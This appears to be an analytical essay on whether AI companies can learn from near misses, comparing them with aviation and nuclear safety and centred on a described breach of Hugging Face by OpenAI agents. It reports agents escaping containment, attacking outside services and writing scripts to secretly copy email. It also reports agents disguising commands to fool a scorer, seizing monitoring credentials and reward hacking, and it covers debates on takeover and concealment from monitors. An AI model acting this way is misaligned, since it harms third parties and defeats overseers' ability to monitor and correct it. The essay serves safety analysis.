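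Developers can also replay many failures by putting the same model in the same situation again and changing one thing at a time, whereas United could only show its chart to a few pilots. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. In one run, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. If the runs were independent, the true rate of runs with such actions was probably between 4 and 15 percent. If the institute changed the test and then had 122 clean runs, the change would almost certainly have helped, because the chance of that happening at the old rate is about 1 in 34,000.

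Replay is harder to use for rare failures. If a failure occurs three times in 141,006 runs, a developer needs about 141,000 clean runs after a fix to have reasonable evidence that it worked. If it hadn't, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in that many runs. Rerunning only the kind of test that failed should take fewer runs. But nobody can responsibly replay an attack on a real company, and outsiders may not be able to replay anything. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days at OpenAI and no access to the model, according to The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*. The argument from replay therefore depends more on what developers could do than on demonstrated results.

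Fixes to AI systems can spread faster than in aviation, where the FAA had to get controllers across the country to change what they said. But a fix can also fall short or create a new fault, which would spread just as quickly. After OpenAI blocked its agents' first way out in July, they found another within days. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that this behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injection, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. If so, correcting one hazard produced another, as happened with NASA's higher-pressure leak check.

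Finally, few companies build the leading models, so a warning needs to reach only a few places. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and the British institute reported its own failures within two weeks, which is evidence that lessons spread between organizations. But they began to spread only after a public attack. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says those agents carried out only "benign tasks". It confirmed the RubyGems attack only on 11 September, so nobody outside the company could have used that earlier warning in July.

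### Why companies might absorb them instead

One argument for pessimism is that each new model is partly a new system. Nageswaran, in *AI does not know what it doesn’t know*, supports this with Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems so complex that nobody can foresee how their parts will interact, and so tightly coupled that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. Nageswaran cites *Agents of Chaos*, an experiment in which 20 researchers spent two weeks attacking agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and authority to act for their owners. The researchers succeeded in 11 documented cases. In one, a fake governance document gave the attacker hidden control over several sessions.

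The experiment is good evidence that AI agents fail in ways nobody listed beforehand. The claim that disaster is inevitable rests on an analogy with nuclear plants and other complex systems, and the nuclear record only partly supports it. The industry had the Three Mile Island accident, but its regulator has since studied hundreds of accident precursors, and the most serious ones have become rare.

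The general type of failure does seem to carry over from one AI system to the next. The New Indian Express's *Questions we aren't asking of AI* (2026) recalls a program, described by OpenAI in 2016, that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle a lagoon forever because that scored more points. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also pursuing a score. Someone who had studied the boat program would have known roughly what to worry about, but not that 1,200 agents would organize themselves to pursue a score. This lesson is much more general than a minimum altitude on a chart, and harder to turn into a specific safeguard.

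The number of failures is also a serious practical problem. Hugging Face's alarms went off during the attack, The New Indian Express reports, but they ranked the intrusion too low to matter. The company later counted roughly 17,600 separate actions by the attackers. But aviation has this problem too, and AI developers could hire specialists to choose which failures to study, as ASRS does.

People can also dismiss a test failure as artificial because the testers removed the usual safeguards or set impossible tasks, and sometimes they will be right. But Thiokol's bench tests of cold O-rings were also artificial, and they were a better guide to the danger than 24 safe landings. A developer can check whether an artificial feature explains a failure by changing that feature and repeating the test. If agents still try to break out when every task is solvable, impossible tasks don't fully explain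 the behavior. There is little direct evidence that developers have dismissed failures as artificial, though the 27 June decision to let OpenAI's test continue may be an example.

Competition gives companies a motive to move on quickly. *Why India must have a plan* argues that a company that pauses gives its rivals an advantage, and says that OpenAI resumed training after a two-week pause. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, so this understates what it did. The article also says that the UK AI Security Institute's time for testing new models before release has reportedly fallen from five weeks to five days. If that is accurate, it is better evidence of pressure than the length of the pause.

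Airlines compete too, but the FAA can order all of them to make the same repair, so none loses customers by being careful. No US agency has issued an equivalent order to AI developers. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to build the tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. This suggests many insiders don't expect companies to manage a slowdown without the government.

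The last argument, that a model may conceal what it did, has no close parallel in aviation. A pilot can lie in a report, but an aircraft does not alter its own flight recorder. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood studied, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. These were small trials meant to fool the automatic scorer, and the investigators did not find that agents had rewritten old records. But the same tricks would have affected what a human reviewer saw. In a later intrusion into OpenAI's computers, agents obtained credentials for the security monitoring tool, according to the article on India.

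This weakens the argument from logs, which is otherwise the strongest reason for optimism. Developers can reduce the problem by storing logs where agents cannot access them and checking them against independent evidence such as network traffic.

### Kapoor and Narayanan, and Cotra

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, seek a middle ground between two reactions to the breach. Many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and expect such failures to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Many security professionals saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly side with the security professionals. They say known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the breach, and extra money is better spent on control than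 on alignment. But they don't think control is solved, because agents keep getting more capable.

They want more research on control, usable tools based on that research, and organizational standards that make sure companies adopt those tools. They also want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. Their earlier paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, argued for reducing uncertainty and building resilience instead of taking drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence.

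Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that better isolation would have stopped this attack. That is only partly reassuring, since NASA also knew how to redesign a booster joint. If a company doesn't use a known method, the problem is organizational, and the company may not use a better method either. Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this, admitting that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing.

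Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is more sceptical of catastrophe. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition and argues that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. But it still treats agents as powerful tools that can do terrible damage. Volition may not matter much for learning from near misses, since people could learn from the stuck valve at Davis-Besse even though a valve has no intentions.

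Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the breach, called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI has also called it a "warning shot", but Cotra's claim is much stronger. Compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, she wrote, the breach felt more than halfway to AI systems taking over. She thought leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation of their own inside an AI company within another six months. Later agents might also hide their tracks better, or companies might play down what they found.

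Her evidence for a large change is good. The earlier cases mostly involved single agents editing a test or finding an answer file, while this one involved hundreds of agents cooperating for days. Her "halfway" figure has weaker support, because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. Her six-month forecast is also less certain, because it extends a trend from a small number of known cases. Readers should treat it as the informed judgement of someone who read the transcripts.

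### Robinson's resignation and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026. He wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that "The time for trial and error is over" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). He criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, from Tom's Hardware, reports his view that this approach effectively guarantees failures and that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any nuclear meltdown.

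In 2025, OpenAI explained its reasoning for iterative deployment. It no longer expected human-level AI to arrive in a single jump, and it argued that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one (quoted in thezvi, *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*). This is close to the case for learning from near misses. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company was leaning towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported.

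Robinson wanted AI companies to use the safety expertise that other industries already have, and he wanted researchers to develop new science to ensure that much more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI, he never knowingly met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

OpenAI replied, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

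The pauses did happen, so the reply is partly persuasive. But the best-documented ones followed the Hugging Face breach, and Robinson's complaint was that OpenAI waits for problems to emerge. The reply, as reported, also does not address the missing expertise. On that point, Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, publicly said that the core of the criticism was correct and that practices adequate for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents.

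Robinson's analogy also needs some care, because aviation and nuclear power became safer partly through trial and error, and the errors killed many people. He can reasonably ask AI companies to start with the methods those industries ended up with. Brundage now regrets helping to spread the term "iterative deployment" because it gave companies a licence for sloppiness. He accepts that some things can be learned only from experience, but says that releasing a product with flaws the company already knows about speeds up shipping without speeding up learning. By that test, companies can learn from an unforeseen failure, but mostly not from repeated prompt injection through a known weakness.

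Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the underlying problem is culture, and that determined companies can get round any rule. In a post on thezvi in October, he credited Anthropic with considerable effort and said the results were noticeable among its technical staff. But he had also met people there who assumed they would muddle through because they ran things better than their competitors. He considered OpenAI's problems much deeper.

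His evidence is largely conversations and public reports, which can show that an attitude exists but not how common it is. The attitude he describes at Anthropic is still worrying, because before the Columbia accident NASA's staff also believed they worked for a reformed and careful agency. Mowshowitz supports Robinson's proposals but thinks they would not be enough for systems far more intelligent than people: "What David wants is what we needed six months ago".

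### If no small failure comes first

Learning from near misses works only if small failures come before the large one and resemble it. In 2025, before any of these incidents, Cotra and Narayanan debated whether AI failures would meet this condition, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

Narayanan gave three reasons to expect warnings. He thought progress would be continuous by default, and that researchers could make it more continuous by testing and releasing systems in the right way. He also said that without continuity there would be no sensible basis for policy, and compared the problem to preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow. This third point is a reason to hope for warnings, but not evidence that they will come.

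Narayanan also argued that meeting weak versions of a problem lets society build an "immune system". He thought that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had not measured the right things. Cotra replied that companies might use their best systems mainly internally, to build better ones, so outsiders would see little until late. She asked him to imagine that the first proper trial showed AI could already guide high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped that earlier tests would show the danger approaching, but he accepted that some kind of pause might be justified in that case, if it would actually keep the capability from attackers.

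Both sides have since found support for their views in the Hugging Face breach. Kapoor and Narayanan say it fits their continuity hypothesis, because the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Cotra answers that the agents were barely trying to hide from people, because they were concentrating on the scorer.

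A simple model shows what they disagree about. For a new kind of failure, let p be the chance that any one occurrence is catastrophic, as in the precursor formula, and let d be the chance that somebody notices an occurrence that isn't. If both stay constant, the chance that a catastrophe comes before anyone has noticed a smaller failure is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

Suppose p is 1 in 100. If people notice half of the small failures (d = 0.5), the chance of no warning is about 2 percent. If agents hide so well that people notice only one in 100 (d = 0.01), it rises to about 50 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how much concealment matters. Kapoor and Narayanan expect good measurement to keep d high, while Cotra expects more capable agents to lower d and raise p. One clumsy attack in July 2026 is weak evidence about either number for later models.

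Small failures also have to resemble the large failure they are meant to help prevent. Cotra fears that agents could set up a hidden operation inside a developer, disable the monitoring and extend their control as companies and governments hand over more work. The intrusion into OpenAI's own computers looks like a small version of the first steps, but no small version of the last step has occurred. A break-in at Hugging Face teaches almost nothing about engineered diseases. Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore build separate defences against specific dangers such as biological attacks and military AI. This is sensible for the dangers they list, but it gives less protection against dangers nobody has thought of.

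Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, defended iterative deployment by saying that if AI turns out to be too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this because of iterative deployment. This argument holds only if people survive the failure they learn from. For failures they would not survive, developers need methods that do not depend on experience, such as the nuclear regulator's calculations of how an accident could unfold, tests of dangerous abilities, and strict limits on what an agent can access.

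Cotra suggested watching how AI companies use their own systems, for example whether they let AI make purchasing decisions or move large sums of money. Narayanan strongly supported this and said that seeing such reliance on AI would substantially change his views. Outsiders have so far had much less access than this would require, and Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail about the breach as it did.
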